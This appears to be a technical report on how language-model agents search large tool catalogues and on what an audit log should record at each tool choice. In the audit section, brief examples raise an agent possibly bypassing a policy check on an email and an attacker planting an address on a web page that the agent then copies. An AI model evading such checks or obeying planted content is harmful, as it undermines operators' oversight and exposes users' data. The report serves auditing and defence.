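# Auditable tool choice in language-model agents: recording each selection and alternating search with execution

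## How a language-model agent finds and uses tools

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model requests an action, receives the result and uses it to produce the next request, until it finishes the task or something stops the run. It acts through tools, which are functions that ordinary software offers to the model, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. An agent with a dozen tools can keep a description of each one in its input text. When there are hundreds or thousands, it usually has to search for a suitable tool before using it. Auditable tool choice makes this search a separate, recorded step, so that another person can later check what the agent chose and from which options. A related rule requires the agent to act after it has searched, which might reduce repeated, fruitless steps.

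### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, keeps the history and can refuse or limit actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model can answer with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it calls the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. This call is only text, and the file isn't opened until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends both the call and its output to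 the history under a shared identifier, and sends the updated history back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model sends the user a message without making another tool call. Bolin counts everything between the user's request and that message as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The run's trace is the time-ordered record of model outputs, calls and results.

Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, give the loop a general form. Starting from a context C₀, and for as long as a termination condition Q(Cₖ, k) is false, the agent carries out two operations:

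yₖ₊₁ = aₖ(Cₖ, g, t)

Cₖ₊₁ = a′ₖ(Cₖ, yₖ₊₁, g, t)

In the first line, the agent takes an action aₖ, given its context, its goal g and a tool t, and obtains an output y. The second line updates the context with that output. Because Q depends on both the context and the step count, a designer can end the run when the model gives a final answer, after twenty steps, or on some combination of the two. The loop that Bolin describes normally ends with the model's final message. That basic cycle does not compare new calls with earlier ones, so a model that requests the same file five times will receive it five times unless someone adds a check.

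### Descriptions, schemas and the context window

The model chooses a tool based on a short text definition. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, this definition contains the function's name, a description of when and how to use it, and a schema for its arguments. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying the fields that data must have and their types. A weather tool might require a `location`, given as a string with city and country, and a `units` field that accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the strict mode described in the guide, the model's calls reliably fit the schema, but they can still be wrong. A call for the weather in Paris, Texas, fits the schema even when the user meant Paris, France, and a call to the wrong tool can fit that tool's schema.

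Tool descriptions can also mislead. Bolin's sample list includes a weather tool named `get-forecast` that takes a latitude and longitude, but its description is about weather alerts for a US state. A person can guess what the programmer intended, but a model choosing among hundreds of such entries must rely on the same few words and cannot ask the programmer.

All of these definitions take up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) that one call to the model can include, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, estimates that a typical setup connecting five services, including GitHub and Slack, can use about 55,000 tokens for definitions before the model does any work. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a companion page for people who build agents, estimates that fifty tools use 10,000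 to 20,000 tokens.

The harness resends the tool definitions with every call to the model, along with a history that grows at each step. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next. If a run starts with p tokens and each step adds m, then n calls send np + mn(n−1)/2 tokens in total. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens that grows by 1,000 a step, a hundred calls send about 5.95 million tokens. Including 55,000 tokens of definitions in the initial prompt adds another 5.5 million. Caching reduces the computation considerably, because the provider can reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but Bolin notes that changing the list of tools mid-conversation can undo that saving.

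When the conversation history exceeds a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted so that outside readers cannot inspect it. The model then continues from this list, but an auditor needs the full history of the run.

Besides taking up space, a large set of tools can make it harder for a model to choose the right one. Anthropic states that Claude's ability to pick the right tool degrades beyond 30 to 50 available tools, and OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Both figures are vendors' rules of thumb. OpenAI calls its number a soft suggestion, and Anthropic's page reports no experiment to support its range.

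### The Model Context Protocol and the growth of catalogues

An agent's tool catalogue is the full set of tools it could use, whether or not their descriptions are in its context. Catalogues have grown largely because connecting a tool has become easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting tools. Whoever runs a service publishes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools, and any application that follows the protocol can use them.

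The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) divides tool use into discovery, selection and invocation. For discovery, the application sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives the tools' names, descriptions and argument schemas. For invocation, it sends `tools/call` with a tool name and arguments, for instance `get_weather` and New York. Selection happens between these two steps, without the server's involvement. The sample call doesn't include the alternatives or the reason for the choice, so anyone who wants that information has to record it separately. This report uses the term "selection record" for a log entry that contains the need, the candidates shown, the tool chosen and the reason given.

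A server may add or withdraw tools and notify the applications connected to it, so today's list of tools does not reliably show what an agent could choose from last month. Under the specification, if a model requests a flight on a past date, the server returns a result marked as an error, and the application should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the date and try again. A second call to the same tool therefore does not by itself indicate a problem.

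Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the July release of the standard, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers included AI companies, online services, a bank and individual open-source programmers. AI has sped up the supply. The share of new servers that showed signs of being built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Public directories have grown as a result. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 of them, including one with 45,340 entries and another with 30,136.

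Many of those entries do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports an attempt to start and contact 400 servers drawn at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 195 of them (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. Those 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, about 14 each. At that average, fifteen working servers give an agent more than 200 tools, so even an ordinary deployment that uses a small part of the public supply can exceed the number vendors advise showing to a model at once. Anthropic accepts up to 10,000 searchable tools in a single request.

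### Two meanings of "search"

The usual remedy is tool search, in which the model starts with a search function and perhaps a handful of frequently used tools, while the other definitions stay out of its context. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model searches the catalogue for the pattern "weather", the service returns a reference to `get_weather` and loads its definition, and the model then calls that tool with the city as an argument. A search returns up to five matches by default. Anthropic reports that the method typically cuts the number of tokens used by definitions by over 85 percent.

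"Search" can also mean looking for information, which is the more familiar use. OpenAI's overview of its tools lists web search and file search alongside tool search. Web search and file search, here called information search, look for facts relevant to the task in web pages or the user's documents. Tool search looks in the catalogue for a tool to use. Execution means running a chosen tool on the task, so a web search is an execution, and an agent that runs twelve of them in a row may not have searched its catalogue at all.

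Much of the research on agents that get stuck studied information search, in which an agent keeps querying the web or an encyclopedia without getting nearer to an answer. Applying those findings to tool search is an inference that calls for caution, because the web is practically inexhaustible and one more query might always turn up something. A tool catalogue is finite and mostly stable during a run, so repeating a search will usually return the same candidates, and an empty result may mean that no suitable tool exists. Fruitless tool searches could therefore be easier to detect than fruitless web searches. A second, differently worded search could also be more worthwhile when the right tool is in the catalogue under a name that the model did not guess.

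### ReAct: alternating reasoning with actions

The practice of interleaving an agent's written reasoning with its actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* expands the model's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", is text that joins the context for later steps but changes nothing outside the model. On question-answering tasks, the model repeated a fixed sequence of thought, action and observation. It could search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. On longer tasks, such as a text game set in a household, the model produced thoughts only occasionally.

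The gains varied by task. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same model acting without thoughts and 29.4% for the model reasoning without actions. In the household game ALFWorld, with the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games and acting alone completed 45%.

Yao and colleagues also reported a frequent error specific to ReAct, in which the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They counted loops among reasoning errors and gave no separate figure for them. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the failed ReAct runs they examined by hand, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without acting. They suspected that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, caused the loops. They also capped HotpotQA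 runs at seven steps. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer took all seven, so a higher cap would have gained little.

One printed game transcript shows how little a thought before each action can help. The agent's thoughts in this variant only restated the current state and the remaining goal. Its task was to put a clean knife on a countertop, but it put down a knife it had never cleaned. It then wrote that it needed to put the knife on the countertop, tried to do so, and received the reply "Nothing happens". It went through the same thought and action five times in all before the printed trace breaks off. Each of those steps included an action, so the run would have satisfied any rule that only required an action at each step.

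*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on ALFWorld-type tasks to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the task, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action. This criticism applies to prompting with examples, which is how Yao and colleagues obtained their main results from a 2022 model. It doesn't settle how much written reasoning helps current models, whose developers train them to produce tool calls.

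ReAct alternates thoughts with actions, not tool searches with tool executions, so its success is not evidence for strict alternation between search and execution. The agents in its Wikipedia experiments had three actions, all described in the prompt, and no tool catalogue to search. Under strict alternation, an agent that has just searched for tools must next execute a tool or end the run. An agent could write a thought before each of ten consecutive tool searches, consistent with ReAct, and break this rule nine times, while an agent that wrote no thoughts could still follow it.

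Anyone who runs an agent with a large tool catalogue faces two questions. The first is whether the trace of a run that went wrong or cost too much shows why the agent chose a particular tool over the others. The second is whether an agent that is still running is making progress on its task or spending its steps on searches and calls that add nothing.

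## Making tool selection a separate step

An agent with every tool description in its context can pick a tool and call it in the same output. The trace then contains the call, but often doesn't show how the model chose the tool. If the agent has to search for the tool first, the trace also contains the query and a list of results, which an auditor can compare with the call that followed. The extra step takes time and tokens, and it introduces a new failure when the search misses the right tool.

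Designers can separate tool selection from execution to different degrees. In *Dynamic ReAct*, Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025) described five designs for agents with hundreds or thousands of MCP tools. The designs range from a single automatic search to a small fixed set of tools through which the agent reaches all the others. They report in the abstract that the approach cuts tool loading by up to half without loss of task completion, but they give no completion rates for any of the five designs. Their ranking therefore reflects their judgement as engineers who tried the designs, supported by worked examples. The examples show how each design changes the evidence available about a tool choice.

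### Selection without a search by the model

The simplest arrangement keeps every tool's description in context. Anthropic's 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* counts 58 tools in the five-service setup described earlier, including 35 from GitHub that take up about 26,000 tokens. An auditor who has the list of definitions that the harness sent can tell which tools the model could have chosen, but not which ones it considered. Anthropic names wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially where tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. If an agent posts a private reminder to a whole channel, an auditor can't tell from the trace whether the model overlooked the tool for single users or misread the request, unless the model wrote something about its choice.

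The baseline design in *Dynamic ReAct* shortens the tool list by using the user's message, unchanged, as a search query. Software converts each tool description into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then does the same for the message and puts the k tools with the closest embeddings into the model's context. This needs no extra model call. The harness can log the message, the k candidates and their similarity scores, but not a model-written description of the tool needed, because the model takes no part in the search.

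Gaurav and colleagues show how this fails when a request involves two applications. A user wanted the agent to review two days of Twitter mentions and direct messages and write a list of response priorities in Google Sheets. The search returned only Twitter tools, including one for a live stream of tweets and one for usage statistics. None could write to a spreadsheet, so the agent could not finish the task. A single embedding represented the whole message, and the Twitter half apparently dominated it. The log of candidates is valuable in such cases because it shows that retrieval failed before the model had any choice to make.

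The search failed in another way when the user asked for a list of unsubscribe links from their inbox. It returned tools that report who has unsubscribed from Mailchimp and Braze marketing lists, which match the word "unsubscribe" but not the task. A larger k makes the list more likely to include the right tool, but also fills the context with tools the model doesn't need.

### Letting the model search, then load

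The next design gives the model a search tool and lets it write its own queries, each about a single action. For the unsubscribe request, from a user who had connected only Gmail, the model wrote "search Gmail emails by date and filter promotional emails". The results were mostly Gmail tools, including one that lists the messages in a mailbox, as the task required. Four of the eight printed results manage Gmail's filter rules, presumably because the query contained the word "filter". An auditor can spot this kind of mistake only if the log includes the query. The harness still loads every result, and in the examples k had to be at least 10 to avoid missing relevant tools.

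Gaurav and colleagues preferred a design with an explicit load step, which they call search and load. The model has two tools:

- `search_tools` accepts several queries at once and finds 20 candidates for each. It removes duplicates, keeps at most five tools per application and returns the remaining list.
- `load_tools` takes the identifiers of the tools that the model has picked from that list, usually fewer than five, and makes them callable.

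On the Twitter request, the model wrote one query about retrieving mentions and direct messages and another about creating a spreadsheet. It then loaded four tools, one each for reading mentions, reading direct messages, creating a spreadsheet and writing values into it. With separate queries, the Twitter half of the request could no longer crowd out the spreadsheet half. The cap of five also limits how much of the list a single application can take up.

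The load call is useful to an auditor because it distinguishes the tools shown to the model from the tools it selected, before any of them runs. With automatic loading, an auditor cannot tell whether the model rejected an uncalled tool or ignored it. This design requires at least two extra model calls whenever the agent needs a tool it has not loaded.

Small changes to the text around the search also affected the choice. The model sometimes tried to run tools that it had found but not loaded, and a reminder at the end of the search results prevented this. Many applications overlap, so the results also showed which ones the user had connected, and the model had instructions to prefer those when two tools were equally suitable. A list of application names in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) made the choice worse. When a user asked for a table comparing project-management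 software, the agent loaded tools for Airtable and Coda, although the user had not asked to put the table in any particular application. A reviewer would need both the system prompt and the search results to understand that choice.

Gaurav and colleagues also tried adding a search for applications before the search for tools. For the unsubscribe request, it returned 15 applications, including Spotify and the scheduling service Calendly, with Gmail in tenth place. The step added a call without significantly improving accuracy. When the model needed a particular application, it could usually get the same tools by naming that application in the query.

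### Fixed tool sets and default tools

In the last of the five designs, the model's list of tools never changes. The list contains one tool for finding applications, one for finding tools, one for reading a tool's description and schemas, and `call_tool`, which runs any tool in the catalogue by its identifier. Because the tool definitions at the start of the prompt stay the same, caching works well and lowers the cost.

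Performance declined in longer conversations, which Gaurav and colleagues attribute to developers optimising language models to call the tools in their list directly. As conversations grew, the models tended to fall back on direct calls and made poor use of the two-step routine of reading a schema and then passing arguments through `call_tool`. The paper gives no figures for the decline.

The design also complicates logging. Every execution appears under the name `call_tool`, so a log that keeps only tool names would show the agent calling the same tool repeatedly. The log has to include the identifier and arguments inside the call. Similarly, a schema check on `call_tool` covers only the outer request, unless the harness separately checks the inner arguments against the schema of the tool that will run.

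In these experiments, the agents kept looking for specialised tools to do generic jobs, such as making a table or searching the web, and often found nothing suitable. Asked to summarise the latest earnings calls of several large technology companies, the model generated six queries, including "stock market earnings information" and "SEC filings company reports". Gaurav and colleagues then added two tools that were always available, `create_table` and `web_search`. The agent used the web search to answer the question and stopped looking for financial-data tools.

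They do not report how many searches the default tools saved. Limiting searches to reduce repetition would have ended this run sooner without giving the agent the tool it needed. Anthropic similarly advises users of its own service to keep the three to five most frequently used tools loaded from the start.

### Better retrieval

The main measured improvement in *Dynamic ReAct* came from the search index, not from any of the five designs. Top-5 accuracy, or how often the first five results contain the expected match, rose from 40% to 60%. Switching from an OpenAI embedding model to Voyage AI's voyage-context-3 raised it to 48%. The remaining 12 points came from having Claude Sonnet 4 expand each tool description before indexing, adding uses and functions that the documentation left implicit. For the query "send email", the baseline search ranked the Gmail tool sixth and left the Outlook tool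 out of the top ten. After both changes, Outlook ranked first and Gmail second.

The added text left top-10 accuracy at 68%, so it seems to have moved tools up the list without finding any that the search had missed. With another Voyage model, voyage-3-large, it changed neither top-5 nor top-10 accuracy. Adding BM25, a standard method of ranking texts by keywords, raised top-10 accuracy to 72% but lowered top-5 accuracy to 56%. Gaurav and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but all their percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 queries. In that case, the rise from 40% to 60% would be a difference of five queries.

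*Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026) tested similar ideas on public benchmarks. Its system first retrieves 15 tools and uses them to divide the user's request into subtasks that fit the available tools. It then retrieves five or ten tools for each subtask, and a model chooses from each short list. This raised recall, the share of the needed tools that the system selected, from 0.208 to 0.323 on the ToolLinkOS benchmark and from 0.300 to 0.347 on ToolRet. On a third benchmark, Ultratool, recall rose from 0.340 to 0.494 according to the abstract, but from 0.247 to 0.465 according to the body of the paper. Expanded descriptions and sample questions, both written by a language model, raised recall within the first ten search results from 0.288 to 0.403.

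Those levels probably understate what current systems can do, because the default model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model several generations old. The direction of the results agrees with the Twitter example, in which separate queries for separate subtasks found tools that a single query missed. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* argues for retrieving a broad set of candidate tools, because later reasoning cannot recover a tool that the search left out. That holds for a system that retrieves once, but an agent that can search again has another chance to find the tool.

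### Deferred loading

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer built-in tool search through deferred loading. With Anthropic's version, the developer still sends the full definition of every tool with each request, but marks most of them `defer_loading: true` to keep them out of the model's context until a search finds them. The model can search with a regular expression or with a natural-language query, for which BM25 ranks the results. Both searches cover the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments.

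The service adds the definitions it finds to the conversation at the current point and leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged, so caching still works, as it did in the fixed-set design. The model can also call the new tools directly. This removes much of the trade-off that Gaurav and colleagues faced.

Each search adds two entries to Anthropic's response, one with the pattern or query and one with the names of the matching tools. The call to the chosen tool follows them. The entries contain no similarity scores, and there is no explicit load step because the service loads every match. A search without matches returns an empty list rather than an error, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic also states that it stores nothing after the response, so any later audit needs the developer's own log.

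Once a model finds a tool, the tool remains available. The model may use a tool in step 40 that it found in step 3, and a reviewer then has to go back 37 steps to see the alternatives. The exception is in Anthropic's software kit for building agents, where an agent has to search for its tools again if the kit compacts the messages in which it discovered them. A repeated search after compaction is therefore normal and not a sign that the agent is stuck.

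OpenAI offers tool search for gpt-5.4 and later models, in two forms. In the hosted form, developers group functions into namespaces, and the model initially sees only each group's name and description. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a customer's open orders, and the log contains a search entry with the path `crm`, an output entry with the definition of `list_open_orders`, and then the call. The search entry shows which group the model opened, but not what it was looking for.

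In the client-executed form, the developer's software runs the search and the developer defines its arguments. OpenAI's example requires a `goal` field, which the model fills with a request for a tool to look up an order's shipping time. This form is better for auditing because the developer can require a description of the tool needed and log every candidate with its score. Anthropic also lets developers supply their own search tool, which has the same advantage.

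Google's Gemini API appears to have no direct equivalent, as its changelog lists no tool search feature between November 2025 and 13 October 2026. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* advises developers with many tools to consider selecting them dynamically, but leaves the mechanism to them. The closest match is a preview feature in Google's Agent Development Kit, where an agent calls `search_skills`, reads the names and descriptions of the matches, and then calls `load_skill`. A skill is a package of instructions that can include scripts and tools, so the agent searches for and loads packages rather than single functions. Google Cloud also runs a registry where organisations can look up approved tools and MCP servers.

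### Reported savings and accuracy

Anthropic's 2025 post illustrates the savings with a set of more than 50 tools. With everything loaded, the context holds about 77,000 tokens before any work begins, of which 72,000 are tool definitions. With tool search it holds about 8,700, including 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the three to five tools found. Anthropic describes this as an 85% reduction, but its own numbers give a larger one:

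(77,000 − 8,700) / 77,000 = 68,300 / 77,000 ≈ 88.7%

The tool definitions alone fall from 72,000 to 3,500 tokens, a reduction of about 95%. The saving of 68,300 tokens applies to every model call in the run. An extra search call early in the run resends roughly 8,700 tokens, so with a catalogue of this size the search step immediately saves more tokens than it adds, at least before caching. Anthropic says that loading every tool is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten.

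The same post reports accuracy on internal tests with large sets of MCP tools. With tool search, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%, which removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about 42% of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or tools. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the company has since released several generations of models and deprecated Opus 4.5. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documentation of tool search contains no accuracy scores for newer models. OpenAI advises developers to compare task completion, token use and latency on their own typical requests.

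An outside test of Anthropic's beta version had less favourable results. Arcade.dev, which sells tools and infrastructure for agents, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 everyday requests, such as sending an email or posting a message in Slack. Searching with regular expressions returned the right tool for 14 requests (56%), and searching with BM25 returned it for 16 (64%). The searches missed `Gmail_SendEmail` and `Slack_SendMessage`.

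Arcade.dev has a commercial interest in the result, and its scoring was strict. It counted a search for YouTube videos as a failure because the service returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`. The search methods differed by only two requests, which is too few to show that BM25 is better. The test covered only retrieval, so its results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's accuracy figures. The test does show that a search over thousands of tools can miss very common ones.

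### How many tools to show

Besides the rules of thumb from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google recommends having at most 10 to 20 active tools. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTPERF06-BP01 Design optimized tool integration strategies* states that models get worse at choosing as the number of tools grows beyond 10 to 15 and recommends showing them 5 to 10, but it gives no data for either range.

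Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, studied the question experimentally. They start from the fact that a longer list is more likely to contain the right tool by chance. Their measure, bits-over-random, corrects for this:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

Here P_obs is the share of requests for which the right tool is in the list, and P_rand is the share that a random list of the same length would achieve. If a catalogue of N tools has one right tool, a random list of K tools contains it with probability K/N. Each additional bit means the search did twice as well relative to chance.

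They then trained a small program to choose the length of the list for each request. It goes down the ranked search results one tool at a time and decides whether to stop or continue. It earns a reward only if the list contains the right tool, and the reward is smaller for longer lists. In a test with 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose one tool from each list:

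| Tools shown | Right tool in the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Shorter lists made the choice easier, but Claude chose the right tool most often from a fixed list of five, by a margin of two requests out of 120. The third column also makes the adaptive method look better than it is, because its short lists tend to contain the right tool when the request is easy. On the 23 requests for which the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time from adaptive lists that contained the right tool and 60.9% of the time from lists of five. But the adaptive lists contained it for only 62.3% of those requests, so Claude's overall success rate with them was about 48%.

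The comparison is fairer for the 78 requests where the search ranked the right tool first, because every list then contained that tool. Claude was right every time when it saw only that tool and 94.9% of the time when it saw five, so the four additional tools caused errors on four of the 78 requests.

Bits-over-random would lead a designer to show one tool here, although showing five produced more right answers. The formula gives about 7.9 bits for one tool and about 6.0 for five. It measures how selective a search is, but a designer also needs to know how often the agent ends up with the right tool.

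A fixed list of five tools never includes one that the search ranked sixth or lower. On ToolBench, a benchmark with 3,251 tools, the adaptive method, which varies the list's length, found the right tool for 16.7% of the requests where the search ranked that tool sixth to twentieth. Over all requests, it found the right tool 61.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a fixed list of five and 77.3% for a fixed list of twenty. Adapting the length did not make up for a poor search. In one test with keyword search, the program learned to show about 81 of 100 candidates, which is close to having no search.

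Five results per search, the default in Anthropic's service, is thus a reasonable starting point. The model can raise that limit when it searches, or search again with different words. But loaded tools accumulate, so ten searches that each return five new tools put 50 definitions in the context. That is the top of the range where Anthropic expects Claude's choices to start getting worse. A log should therefore let a reader reconstruct all the tools loaded at the time of a choice, including those from earlier searches.

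### The designs compared

The table below sets out the main designs. The entries on retrieval risk draw on the examples and tests above, which used different catalogues and models. The extra calls are those the agent makes before it can run a tool for the first time.

| Design | Token cost | Extra model calls | Retrieval risk | What the harness can log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All descriptions in context | Highest, and repeated with every call | None | None, though wrong choices become more likely as the list grows | The full list sent to the model and the call |
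| One retrieval from the user's message | k definitions | None | High when a request involves several applications | The message, the candidates with their scores, and the call, but no need stated by the model |
| Search tool with automatic loading | The search tool plus every result, usually three to five definitions per search | One per search | Depends on the query and the index, but the model can search again | The query or group opened, the tools returned and the call; scores only if the developer runs the search |
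| Search followed by an explicit load | The list of candidates plus the few definitions loaded | At least two | As with automatic loading, and the model may also pass over the right candidate | The queries, the candidates, the tools loaded and the call |
| Fixed set for searching, inspecting and calling | A few constant definitions that cache well, plus each schema the model reads | At least two | As with other searches, and models use the indirect calls less well in long conversations | The queries, the candidates, the tools inspected, and the identifier and arguments inside each `call_tool` request |

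## What to record at each tool choice

An audit of an agent usually starts with a complaint. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed something it shouldn't have. The company wants to know what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. If the agent may have picked the wrong tool, the company also needs to know which other tools the agent could have used.

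### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues separate three terms. Accountability is the goal: an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policies and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of a system that produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. The outcome of an audit has five parts:

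V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it occurred. The verdict ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record against changes. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability:

| Dimension | Part | What Nian and colleagues measure |
|---|---|---|
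| Action recoverability | s | The share of relevant actions in the record, and the share of needed fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | The share of the run's phases in the record, and how much of the run is missing |
| Policy checkability | ν | The share of policies that the record can decide, and the delay before a violation becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | r | The share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length recovered |
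| Evidence integrity | σ | The strength of protection on a scale from 0 to 3, and the time needed to verify it |

A record can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a log lists every database call but omits the arguments and the returned data, it covers all the actions, but nobody can reconstruct them from it. A record should also include the events that led to an action. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the final email, a reader can't tell whether this happened or the agent bypassed the check.

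Nian and colleagues count an execution as auditable when its measures reach thresholds that the operator sets. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so their definition is more useful for finding gaps in a log than for certifying one. They argue that the five dimensions are complete but acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

### When a policy becomes undecidable

The framework covers structural policies, which software can check mechanically, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a policy against a record gives one of three results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means the record is not enough to tell. The result is ⊥ if even one field the policy needs is missing from the records of every step that could supply it.

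The proof takes one line, since a decision needs all the fields and the combined record lacks one. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. In practice, more logging doesn't help if it still omits a required field. A log of a million tool calls without an approval field cannot settle a single case under the approval policy. An empty approval field could mean that nobody approved the call or that nobody recorded the approval, so the harness should write an explicit value such as "not required" or "refused".

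This result does not cover policies that depend on what a text means. For example, even when every field is present, someone has to interpret the text to apply a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

### Evidence on cost, current practice and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of evidence, all from tools they developed. The first, a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner classed 269 of them (44%) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. Tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64%.

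These findings concern security, and the scan did not measure how well the projects log their actions. Nian and colleagues argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. Findings from such a scanner also need to be checked for false positives. A later version reported 680 findings in the assistant OpenClaw, and automatic triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

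Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks the arguments against policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues estimate that a model call takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of even the shortest call.

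Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless calls has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. This would probably bother users more than the delay. But the false alarms come from the policy check, and an operator can record calls without blocking any.

The third set concerns missing logs. A method called implicit execution tracing uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's word choice while several agents write a joint text, which leaves a statistical signature. With four to six agents, an auditor who had the key could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a test that stripped all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the baseline methods. The method can recover who wrote a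 passage, but not an approval or a list of candidate tools that nobody recorded.

Nian and colleagues examined only open-source projects and have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system. The evidence shows that detailed records can be made with little overhead, but not how often they lead auditors to the right verdict.

### The fields of a selection record

Nian and colleagues list the actions that matter to an audit: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Their list does not include the choice of a tool. Information about that choice is needed when a policy or an auditor's question depends on it, and those questions determine the fields of the selection record.

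The record starts with the need, such as "count one customer's unpaid invoices", and the query the agent sent to the tool search. Keeping both helps a reviewer distinguish a misinterpreted task from a badly worded search. In the Gmail example from *Dynamic ReAct*, the model interpreted the request correctly, but the search returned tools for managing filter rules because the query contained the word "filter".

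The next field records the catalogue's version, because its tools can change between runs and a developer can rewrite a tool's description without changing its name. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing hashes of tool schemas. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes it. The harness can store each definition once and put only its hash in later records.

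The record should also include the model version and the system prompt, because both affect the choice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were live at the time, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix.

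The record should list each candidate tool with its rank, its score and any property that a policy refers to, such as whether the tool can change data. The list should contain only tools that the agent had permission to use. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, an agent harness in which a tool is permitted if the user, the organisation, the workflow and several other layers all allow it and no explicit denial applies. The record should also include the tools still loaded from earlier searches.

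After the candidates, the record should list the chosen tool and the model's stated reason. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, stores the proposed tool and arguments but deliberately leaves out the model's raw reasoning. A one-sentence explanation is a compromise that takes little storage and lets a reviewer compare it with the candidates. The explanation may not be the real cause of the choice, so the record should store it separately from facts the harness observed.

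The origin of a tool argument can matter as much as its value. Suppose an agent emails a contract to an outside address. If the user typed the address, the call is probably fine. If the agent copied it from a web page, an attacker may have planted it. The tool call looks the same in both cases. A harness can often find the origin by searching earlier messages and results for the exact value. This fails when the model has reworded the value, and a short number may match by coincidence.

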